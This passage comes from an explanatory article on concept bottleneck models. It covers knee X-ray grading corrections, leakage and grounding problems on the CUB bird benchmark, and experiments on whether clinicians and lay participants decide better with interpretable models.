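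A hospital might prefer to keep the standard network and look for the findings inside it afterwards. Koh and colleagues tried this with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal values, fitted to predict a concept. The probes' estimates correlated with the radiologists' scores at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 for the bottleneck's. This counts against relying on post-hoc explanation here, because a network that never had to represent bone spurs may not represent them well enough for an explanation to use them. Even an accurate probe would not show how to change the network's estimate of one finding without affecting the rest.

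### Correcting a missed bone spur

A doctor can make that kind of change in a bottleneck model. Suppose, for simplicity, that f is a weighted sum of four findings on the inner side of the knee, each scored from 0 to 3. The numbers below are illustrative. The encoder almost misses a spur on the thigh bone, scoring it 0.2, and a radiologist checks the X-ray and changes the score to 2.

| Finding | Weight | Encoder's score | Contribution | After correction |
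|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Narrowed joint space | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spurs, thigh bone | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Spurs, shin bone | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sclerosis, shin bone | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Predicted grade | – | – | 1.06 | 1.60 |

The nearest whole grade rises from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 3 on the original scale. This could matter to the patient because, according to *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026), hospitals typically consider knee replacement only at grade 3 or above. The other scores don't change, so if the encoder also underestimated the sclerosis, the radiologist has to correct that separately.

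Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the encoder's scores with the recorded ones, starting with the finding whose correction had helped most on separate data. Correcting two findings cut the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. When they replaced all ten, the independent bottleneck did best because its f had learned from radiologists' scores. Corrections also improved the bird results, but a large improvement required several.

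Corrections did not always help models that were accurate beforehand. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01 graded slightly worse after correction because its ten numbers no longer closely matched the findings. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum, as in the example above, than when it was a small neural network, and Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

The drop to 0.3 probably overstates what a hospital would gain. No doctor took part, so the corrections included none of the errors a doctor might make, such as overlooking a spur or changing a score that was already right. Radiologists also use these same findings to decide the grade, so a corrected finding supplies part of the answer. For people who never reached grade 2, the zeros for spurs and sclerosis came from the grade itself. *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2025)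 reports that corrections on images from unfamiliar sources often require specialist knowledge and do not consistently help. Whether doctors decide better with such models is a separate question, posed in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026).

### Changed backgrounds and reversed patterns

The bottleneck had a clearer advantage when the test images differed from the training images. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own type of background, so that all robins might appear against the sky, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, and the bottleneck models between 48.2 and 49.6 percent. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the training images showed it against many backgrounds, and the encoder was less likely to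 associate it with any one of them. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily reduce errors in this way.

Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, ran a similar test on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. In their training data, images with a condition came from one group and images without it came from another, such as two hospitals. The test data reversed this pattern. They built five such datasets for each type of image, using differences in sex, age, race or skin colour, body position or site, and hospital or data source.

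The concepts in this bottleneck model come from medical literature. A language model generates 150 questions from passages in sources such as textbooks or PubMed, a database of medical articles. One example is whether an X-ray shows "ground-glass opacity". A second language model marks which reports from a separate collection of 377,110 chest X-rays imply a yes to each question, and those answers are used to train one small classifier per concept. A weighted sum of the concept scores gives the diagnosis, and training penalises weights whose direction conflicts with medical knowledge. Skin images had no reports, so a model that can process images generated captions for them.

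The table shows average accuracy in percent. "Ordinary" refers to ten other datasets with no artificial pattern.

| Model | X-ray, same pattern | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, ordinary | Skin, same pattern | Skin, reversed | Skin, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque network | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Opaque network with concept training | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
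| Bottleneck from PubMed | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 70.5 | 78.1 |

The opaque network had mostly learned to recognise the group instead of the disease. When the two groups of X-rays came from different collections, its accuracy fell from 99.9 to 0.1 percent. The bottleneck was much less affected by the false pattern, probably in part because its concept classifiers had been trained on other images. Its 58.8 percent accuracy on reversed X-rays is still poor, since guessing would score 50. Real data seldom contain such a perfect false pattern, so the experiment is better evidence that concepts can help than of how much they would help in a hospital.

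Much of the benefit was again possible without a bottleneck. An opaque network trained on the same concept data reached 55.1 percent on X-rays with the false pattern reversed, close to the bottleneck's 58.8. On skin images the bottleneck led by more, 11.4 points. When the images had no false pattern, the bottleneck was 2.9 points more accurate than the first opaque network on X-rays, though another opaque method did slightly better than both. On skin images the bottleneck was 6.2 points less accurate than the first opaque network, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the lack of a large collection of skin images with descriptions.

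### Accuracy in newer medical models

Bottlenecks still lose little accuracy on some medical images. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the same image network with and without a bottleneck. The bottleneck lowered the AUC from 0.935 to 0.918 on breast ultrasound and from 0.824 to 0.818 on mammograms, small differences given the variation between runs. On bird images, however, it lowered accuracy from 85.7 to 67.0 percent.

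Their own system, MedCBR, did better than either version, with AUCs of 0.942 and 0.840. It computes the diagnosis directly from the image features and reports concepts alongside it, so correcting a concept would leave the diagnosis unchanged. Its accuracy is therefore better evidence for using concepts in training than for the bottleneck.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its model estimates how likely each disease is to produce each finding, then uses Bayes' rule to infer the disease from the findings. Suppose pneumonia produces cloudy patches with probability 0.6, heart failure with probability 0.5, and other causes with probability 0.1. A patient with both diseases then has patches with probability 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9), or 0.82. A radiologist specified which diseases could produce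 which of the 11 findings, and the algorithm adjusted the probabilities only for those links.

The model reached an AUC of 0.797. A version that learned the links without the radiologist scored 0.763, a bottleneck with a decision tree 0.736, and an ordinary image network 0.683. Medical knowledge about the links clearly helped within this design. The comparison with the ordinary network is less fair, because that network had no concept labels. Software had also extracted the findings and the diagnoses from the same written reports, so they are more closely related than they would be if they came from independent readings.

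Performance on the knee task depends heavily on good concept labels. Irfan and colleagues had 8,260 knee X-rays, but specialists had marked the findings on only 400 to 500 of them. Their system measures the joint space, spurs and sclerosis and summarises them in 50 numbers. A model that used only these numbers graded 54 percent of knees correctly, and one that also used the image graded 66 percent correctly. Their agreement with the radiologists was 0.63 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

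The detectors for individual findings were weak. On the same scale, agreement on spurs averaged 0.38 and was only 0.10 on the outer side of the thigh bone. The sclerosis detector had an AUC of 0.61, not far above guessing. A bottleneck cannot recover what its encoder misses. Koh and colleagues had findings for every training X-ray.

### Opaque teachers and concepts named by software

Recent methods try to reduce the loss of accuracy through distillation, which trains a concept model to imitate an opaque one. The concept model learns from the opaque model's scores for every possible answer as well as from the correct answer. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested distillation on everyday photographs. On one collection, it raised the concept model's accuracy from 82.3 to 85.5 percent, closing about a third of the gap to the opaque model's 91.3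 percent. On a harder collection of scenes, it closed about an eighth of the gap.

Tapli and colleagues also found that some concept models reach high accuracy even when their "concepts" are random strings of letters. This happens if both g and f only compute weighted sums. Two successive weighted sums are equivalent to one, so the model can classify the image as though the concepts were not there. Adding a non-linear step to g made the choice of concepts matter, and irrelevant ones then lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the first collection.

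Other methods do without human concept labels. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of unnamed patterns that an algorithm has found inside an image network. It compares a concept model with an opaque teacher model that uses the same network. In each round, it looks for the images on which the two disagree most and adds to the concept model the pattern that best explains the difference. Software then proposes names for the patterns, for instance by editing images to check whether a pattern responds to colour or shape. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), a language model also screens the candidate patterns and is supposed to reject any that only describe the background.

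The method of Stammer and colleagues classified seven types of skin lesion with accuracy within two percentage points of its teacher model's. It needed 135 concepts to reach 90 percent of its own full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98 percent, far more than a dermatologist could check for each patient. The teacher model was also weak on this task, so coming close to it is a modest achievement.

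A concept model that imitated Yang and colleagues' opaque network would probably copy its reliance on the hospital too, which would undo the main advantage they found. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge that their method reproduces a teacher's shortcuts, and they recommend that people check the proposed names. They expect shortcuts to be easier to spot in a short list of concepts, which is plausible for tasks that need a few dozen.

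### The cost of labels and of missing findings

Expert labels remain the most reliable source of concepts, but radiologists' time is expensive. Rafferty and colleagues avoided much of the cost by searching existing reports for phrases that a radiologist had linked to each finding. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes a model that learns from a small number of expert labels and generates provisional labels for the remaining images. Labels made with less expert input need more checking. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, make checking easier by tying each concept to a place in the image, so that a doctor can see whether a "bone spur" score came from the edge of the bone or from somewhere irrelevant. Their model was about as accurate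 as standard bottlenecks.

Even perfect labels cannot help with a finding that is not on the list. *Concept frustration* (2026) points out that a bottleneck may be less accurate than an opaque model when an answer depends strongly on unlisted concepts. The knee model has no score for cysts, so a radiologist who sees one has nowhere to enter it. Adding rare findings to the list made the grades less accurate, because the encoder could not learn them from so few examples.

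Developers can instead let some information pass directly from the image to the grade. The model could then take a cyst into account even if the list of findings doesn't include cysts. But this information could also include signs of bone spurs, so a radiologist who corrected the spur score could no longer be sure that the grade reflected only her correction.

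## A bird benchmark that shows where concept models get their accuracy

Information that the concepts' names do not express can affect a concept model's answer, even when the model has no direct path from the image to the answer. Small differences between concept scores can carry this information, an effect researchers call leakage.

A related problem is poor grounding. A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would look at for that concept. For example, a "curved beak" score is poorly grounded if it responds to the plumage of a species that usually has a curved beak rather than to the beak itself, even if the score is nearly always right.

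Both problems are easy to miss on CUB, the standard collection of bird photographs for testing concept models. Researchers usually report how many species and attributes a model gets right, which doesn't show what it based its answers on. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Poeta and colleagues, October 2026) tests how much of this accuracy the named attributes can explain.

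### A hidden signal in two scores

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes how a model could tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". It should do no better than guessing, because cats and dogs have both features. But the concept encoder could score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs, and the label predictor could then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

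In the illustrative numbers below, the label predictor multiplies the difference between the scores by 200 and converts the result, z, to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Photograph | "Fur" | "Tail" | z | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.93 | 4 | 98% |
| Dog | 0.93 | 0.95 | −4 | 2% |
| Dog, "fur" corrected to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Dog, both corrected to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% |

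If someone sees that the dog has fur and correctly sets that score to 1, the model's prediction changes to "cat". Correcting both scores removes the hidden signal, so the prediction is no better than chance.

Joint training encourages this arrangement. On the usual logarithmic measure of error, lowering one score from 0.95 to 0.93 adds only about 0.02 to the concept error, while the error in the answer falls from 0.69 to 0.02. In the notation of information theory, a score ĉ leaks information about the answer y if

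I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

where c is the true concept and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. They then trained a separate label predictor to tell from the encoder's two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The true concept labels couldn't help, since both were "no" for every image, but the predictor was right 69 percent of the time. The scores reflected how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, so they carried some information about its shape.

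In another of their tests, the answer depended on three independent concepts, and the model had labels for only two. A network that received the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875. The concept model reached 0.999 because its two scores also carried information about the third concept.

Havasi and colleagues recommend passing only a yes or no for each concept to the label predictor. In the example above, the label predictor would then receive the same input for cats and dogs. This restriction usually lowers accuracy, so they add some unnamed concepts and have the encoder base each concept prediction partly on its earlier ones.

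Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training requires a score to contain all the information about its concept but does not stop it from containing more, and that a score could even encode the whole image. They add a penalty for any variation in a score that the concept's label does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the encoder's internal value towards 3 if the label is yes and −3 if it is no.

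Neither remedy ensures grounding if the labels themselves do not describe the image, and on CUB they often do not.

### Labels for species rather than photographs

Online workers made CUB's original labels. One worker per photograph marked which of 312 attributes the bird had and how certain they were of each mark. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If workers had marked black wings in most photographs of a species, the researchers labeled every photograph of that species as having black wings. They also dropped attributes that few species had, which left 112.

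The species labels agree with the workers' marks in only about 82 percent of cases. Keeping only the marks that workers were most certain about raises the figure to just 84 percent. Saralajew and colleagues give three reasons:

- A typical attribute may be out of sight, for example because a branch hides the legs.
- The vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females.
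- Workers made mistakes, in one case marking body and tail attributes on a photograph that showed only the head.

A model that matched the workers' marks exactly would therefore score about 82 percent against the species labels. The two established types of model in the audit score about 95 percent. They can do this only by partly recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes, including some the photograph does not show.

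Saralajew and colleagues also measured how well the attributes alone identify a species. They gave the workers' marks for each photograph to three kinds of classifier, and the best identified 37.5 percent of the birds. A jointly trained bottleneck identified 72.6 percent. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept internally by a list of numbers but shows the user a single score, identified 76.9 percent. When trained on the workers' marks instead of the species labels, these two models identified 58.2 and 67.5 percent.

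The 37.5 percent is not a strict limit, because the marks contain errors and a photograph can show degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no mark cannot record. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from legitimate evidence, and further tests were needed to find out how much.

### Rebuilding answers, restricting the view and blurring parts

Saralajew and colleagues first tested whether the scores a user sees are enough to reproduce the model's answers. They fitted a simple classifier to the scores, then fitted another after rounding each score to yes or no. The table shows the percentage of species identified.

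| Model and training labels | Model itself | From its scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint bottleneck, species labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embedding model, species labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Joint bottleneck, workers' marks | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding model, workers' marks | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The concept embedding model clearly uses information that its user cannot see. With the workers' marks, a classifier using only the model's visible scores is 15 points less accurate than the model itself, while one using its internal lists of numbers reaches 68.6 percent. The joint bottleneck's gap is small and may only reflect a difference in how the two classifiers learned.

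Rounding makes almost no difference to models trained on species labels. Each species has its own pattern of yeses and noes, so an encoder that recognises the species can pass that information on through the pattern. Havasi and colleagues' remedy would not prevent this.

Next, the researchers limited how much of the photograph each score could depend on. They used images 224 pixels wide and trained the encoders only to predict attributes, with species labels. A simple classifier then identified the species from the scores.

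| Area behind each score | Attributes correct | Species identified |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 43% |
| Patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 16% |

Much of the information about species seems to have come from outside the small area where a person would look for an attribute. The drop from 72 to 43 percent probably overstates how much, because a small patch can also cut off real evidence, such as the shape of a wing, and the encoders differed in more than patch size. Joint training with 33-pixel patches raised species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but made the attribute scores less reliable as descriptions of the bird, with their accuracy falling from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

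Because the patches were small, the researchers could also find which part of the photograph had produced a score. With species labels, the strongest patch was near the correct body part for 80 percent of head attributes, 18 percent of body attributes and 1 percent of tail attributes. The head is distinctive, and every photograph of a species has the same labels, so the head also predicts the label for the tail. Training on the workers' marks instead raised the figure for body attributes to 46 percent and for tail attributes to only 8 percent, while the figure for head attributes fell to 59 percent.

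The last test blurred the body part that an attribute describes. In the concept embedding model, this lowered the attribute's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it about half as much. Yet the model named a different species in 19.4 percent of cases, and a user watching the scores would have had little idea why. In the model with 33-pixel patches, the score fell by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random area.

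These results come from a single dataset with unusually poor labels, so the size of the effects may not carry over to medical images.

### High accuracy with wrong or random concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, compared several models on CUB that select a limited number of the 312 original attributes for each photograph. They measured each model's concept precision, which is the share of its selected attributes that workers had marked as present in the photograph.

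| Model | Species identified | Attributes used per photograph | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 83.2% | about 51 | 15.3% |
| Highest Clarity score | 77.5% | about 11 | 53.8% |

The most accurate model used no attribute labels. It took its scores from CLIP, a network that estimates how well a phrase matches an image. The model's precision was 15.3 percent, not much better than picking attributes at random. Random picks would be right roughly one time in ten, based on two example birds in the paper that have 28 and 30 marked attributes. The other model learned from the workers' marks. Its accuracy was less than six points lower, and its precision was more than three times as high.

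The Clarity score combines accuracy A, precision P and the share S of attributes that the model leaves unused:

Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/P + 1/S)

One low value is enough to keep the result low. The most accurate model scores only 0.33, compared with 0.72 for the other.

Concepts that have nothing to do with the task can also produce high accuracy, as Tapli and colleagues found with random strings of letters. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) used random phrases from a dictionary as concepts. On photographs of ten kinds of everyday animals and vehicles, accuracy was 89.2 percent with 60 random phrases and about 91 percent with 60 relevant ones. On CUB, it was 52.2 percent with 400 random phrases and 65.1 percent with 400 relevant ones.

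In these models, CLIP represents each image as 512 numbers, and every concept score is a weighted sum of them. A few hundred different sums preserve most of the information, whatever the developer names the sums. Wang and Paschke reduce the problem by splitting the task into a tree of smaller decisions, each with its own short list of concepts. On the everyday photographs, accuracy with random phrases fell to 76.5 percent, while relevant concepts still gave 91.6 percent. But on CUB, the model still identified 47.1 percent of the birds with random phrases.

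A developer who wants to credit a model's accuracy to its concepts should therefore first repeat the test with irrelevant ones.

### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and the model will be too inaccurate to use unless the missing information reaches the label predictor some other way.

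To test this, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's 112 attributes. A bottleneck trained to avoid leakage identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A hybrid model, which passed 500 unnamed numbers to the label predictor along with the 22 scores, identified 73.3 percent. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.939 and 0.937.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the concepts and the unnamed part together contain everything in the image that bears on the answer, and if the information about each concept is in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage this, training also penalizes the error that remains when all the concepts are set to their true values. Corrections improved the hybrid model's answers when it was trained with this penalty, but had little effect otherwise.

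The hybrid model also used the named attributes much as the model without leakage did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five attributes with the largest weights were the same in both models. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared an average of 4.5. But this comparison leaves out the combined effect of the 500 unnamed numbers, which presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

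Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept model can fully explain its predictions when the concept list is incomplete, with or without leakage. That is true if the explanation must cover everything that determines the species. But if it only has to cover what determined the model's answer, a model without leakage has an advantage, because its concept scores fully account for its answer, even a wrong one.

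The position paper also acknowledges that leakage may make it easier for a model to learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but fail elsewhere. It sets this concern aside because other neural networks have the same problem. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless, but they want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

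### Corrections that make the answer worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions do not guarantee that corrections help. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that a model can meet the second condition exactly and come as close as desired to meeting the first, yet still make much larger errors after a true correction. The correction changes the concept score but not the unnamed numbers. The label predictor may have learned to rely on the score and those numbers together, including the encoder's usual mistakes, and the new combination may never have occurred during training.

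Interventions that correct only some concepts matter most in practice, because few users will check every concept. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 CUB attributes, then simulated corrections in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting all 50 attributes slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2 percent of the orders, the average error was at some stage higher than with no corrections. The problem was worse when the chosen attributes left more of the answer unexplained.

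The researchers then added a second training term that penalises harmful steps:

penalty = average of max(0, error after a correction − error before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent, and accuracy before any correction stayed at about 78 percent. The average worst increase in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

The 91.2 percent is less alarming than it sounds, because an order counts as harmful if the error rises even slightly above its starting value at any stage. But these errors are averages over many photographs, and a correction that does little harm on average could do much more in a single case. The simulated corrections were also always accurate and came in random order, whereas a doctor would probably start with the findings that seemed most important and would sometimes be wrong.

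### Relying on a concept's name

A radiologist who corrects a "bone spur" score expects the label predictor to use it as a measure of bone spurs. If the encoder had raised the score whenever the whole joint looked worn, the label predictor would have learned to use it as a sign of general wear, and the correction could change the grade by the wrong amount.

This is less likely with the knee data than with CUB, because radiologists scored the findings on individual X-rays. But people who never reached grade 2 were given zeros for spurs and sclerosis based on their grade, much as CUB's labels were based on species, so an encoder could learn to predict those zeros from any sign of a healthy knee.

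The radiologist also cannot treat the model's weights as medical evidence. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnoses Parkinson's disease from movement data. Its "increased tremors" score may predict the disease well even if tremors themselves are only weakly related to it in those data, because the score may also contain other information about how the patient moves.

Grounding matters to a safety engineer even if nobody corrects a score. A safety case might cite a "pedestrian ahead" score as evidence that a car detects people. If the score depends mainly on zebra crossings, it could be accurate in city tests and fail when someone walks along an unlit country road. The engineer can check this by blurring the pedestrian in recorded images, then blurring the crossing instead, and comparing how far the score falls.

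How much leakage is acceptable depends on the use. A radiologist who mainly wants an accurate grade might reasonably choose the hybrid model and treat its concepts as a partial explanation, if tests cover the few corrections she is likely to make. An engineer could not claim that the listed concepts account for every decision the same model makes, because 500 of its inputs have no names.

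## Whether people decide better with a concept model

Koh and colleagues only simulated corrections, so it takes an experiment with people to show whether a concept model improves their decisions.

The experiment also needs the right comparison. Let U be people's accuracy without help, P their accuracy when they see a model's predictions, and E their accuracy when they see the same predictions with an explanation. Then

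E − U = (P − U) + (E − P)

A concept model can help people decide better through its predictions, which an opaque model can also provide, and through its explanations. Comparing people who see explained predictions with people who see the predictions alone measures what the explanations add. If doctors score 60 percent unaided, 70 percent with predictions and 72 percent with explained predictions, the whole system raises their score by 12 percentage points, but the explanations account for only 2 of them.

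### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues measured all three quantities in two experiments with 705 people. In the first, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people looked at photographs from CUB and decided which of two sparrow species each one showed.

Both tasks used a concept bottleneck model that predicted the label from a weighted sum of six yes-or-no concepts. The email concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", which readers can reasonably interpret differently, while the bird concepts included features anyone can look for, such as "striped chest" and "white throat". To avoid CUB's labelling problems, the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the labels by hand.

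They assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- no support
- the model's answer only
- the model's answer and its six concepts
- the same information, with the option of switching any concept on or off and seeing the model recompute its answer

Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. Participants got no feedback on their answers. The table shows the percentage of items they classified correctly.

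| Condition | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On both tasks, people who saw concepts did better than people without support. They also scored 2 to 4 points higher than people who saw only the model's answer, but none of these differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that concepts add nothing, because with roughly 90 people per group and ten items per person, chance alone can move the difference between two groups by nearly 4 points in either direction. The experiments could easily have missed a real gain of 2 or 3 points.

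The small gains also seem to have arisen differently for emails and birds. With emails, concepts helped people resist the model's mistakes. On the items it got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only its answer. Because the model was wrong on just two items in ten, this 13-point advantage adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy. With birds, people with fixed concepts were right on 90 percent of the items the model got right, compared with 85 percent for people who saw only its answer. On the items the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts did no better than those who saw only its answer. The overall figures imply that they were right on about half of these items, compared with roughly 69 percent for unaided people, although differences this large could be chance with so few model errors per person.

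### Who changed the concepts

People mostly used the switches as intended. In the bird task, they changed 33 percent of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5 percent of those it got right. In the email task, the figures were 22 and 9 percent, which is consistent with its concepts being vaguer. Changing a concept was associated with better answers only in the bird task, where people were right on 88 percent of the items on which they changed a concept and 79 percent of the rest. In the email task, the figures were 82 and 83 percent.

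About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. When Bogani and colleagues left these people out of the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 percent, significantly higher than the 79 percent for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049).

This comparison is less fair than the original one. Random assignment makes two groups alike on average, but the people who chose to use the switches may have been more careful or more interested than those who did not. The group that saw only the answer still included its less careful members, because nothing in that condition identified them. The published averages imply that the people who never used a switch scored about 77 percent, so removing them would have raised the average of the group with switches even if the switches had no effect.

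The researchers reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same exclusion made no difference in the email task. This supports their argument somewhat, but careful people may have had more to gain from closely inspecting an unfamiliar bird than from inspecting a familiar kind of email. An experiment could settle the question by requiring everyone in one group to check the concepts before answering.

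The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the bird experiment, most of them for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed, 130 had no support, 38 saw only the answer and 9 could change concepts. The people left in the groups with less support were therefore probably more attentive, which would make the concepts look less helpful than they were. After the first 400 people, the researchers stopped assigning participants entirely at random so that they could fill the depleted groups, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

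Average trust in the model did not differ significantly between the conditions. However, one of eight statements said that the system could do the task better than a novice, and people who had used the switches agreed with it less than people who saw only the answer. Their median rating on a seven-point scale was 3.5 instead of 4 for emails and 4 instead of 5 for birds. Self-selection limits this result too, because people chose whether to use the switches. Bogani and colleagues suspect that people lost some trust when they noticed wrongly detected concepts, in which case the lower rating may have been more accurate.

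They conclude that concept models are most likely to help when users are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to verify and users are willing to interact with them. In job application screening, the concepts may often be hard to verify. A recruiter checking the label "shows initiative" on an application has to make the same sort of judgement as a reader checking the label "operational tone" on an email.

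### Apartment prices and a visible formula

Earlier experiments give more reason for caution. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four, in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight inputs. Some people saw the inputs and their weights, while others saw the model as a black box. For the ordinary apartments, every version made the same prediction, so only the presentation differed.

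People who saw the two-input formula were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have made them more accurate, because on ordinary apartments the model's estimates were better than theirs.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who saw the weights could have spotted the problem, but they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

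Too much information seems to have been part of the cause. In the fourth experiment, some people also saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared. In the third, people had to write down their own estimate before they saw the model's, and those who saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. This version also measured how far people moved towards the model:

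weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and then changes the estimate to $1,100,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75. The average weight of advice was about the same for the two-input formula as for the eight-input black box.

These participants had no special knowledge of property and little at stake, and they had to read the formula while making a decision. The researchers in the pneumonia project were specialists, and they noticed the asthma rule while examining a model before anyone used it. The apartment experiments are therefore evidence against relying on a visible formula to protect users in individual cases, but much weaker evidence against inspecting a model before its release.

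### Heatmaps and a biased X-ray model

Expertise alone does not solve the problem. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and diagnosed the cause. An AI model rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap showing which areas of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

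Unaided, the clinicians were right about 73 percent of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them, so the heatmaps added 1.5 points.

The researchers also built models with deliberate faults, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely for any patient aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the heatmap marked the collar bones and spine, where bone density reveals a patient's age, and left the lungs unmarked. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

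A heatmap is a post-hoc explanation that shows where a model's evidence was but not what it was. A concept model could have warned the clinicians much more plainly by showing a score for "low bone density", but only if its developers had included that concept. Otherwise, information about age might have leaked into the diagnosis through the scores for legitimate findings.

### Trials of readable models with clinicians

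The largest reported gain from a readable medical model comes from a study of EEGs, the brain-wave recordings intensive care units use to detect seizures and similar patterns that can lead to brain damage. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes a case-comparison model that scores each recording for six categories of pattern. Rudin is one of the paper's senior authors.

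Eight people, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, at least two weeks apart. None of them was an EEG specialist. In one round they also saw the model's scores and a stored recording similar to the new one, and the researchers randomly chose who would have this help first. Average accuracy was 47 percent without help and 71 percent with it. Participants took about 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without.

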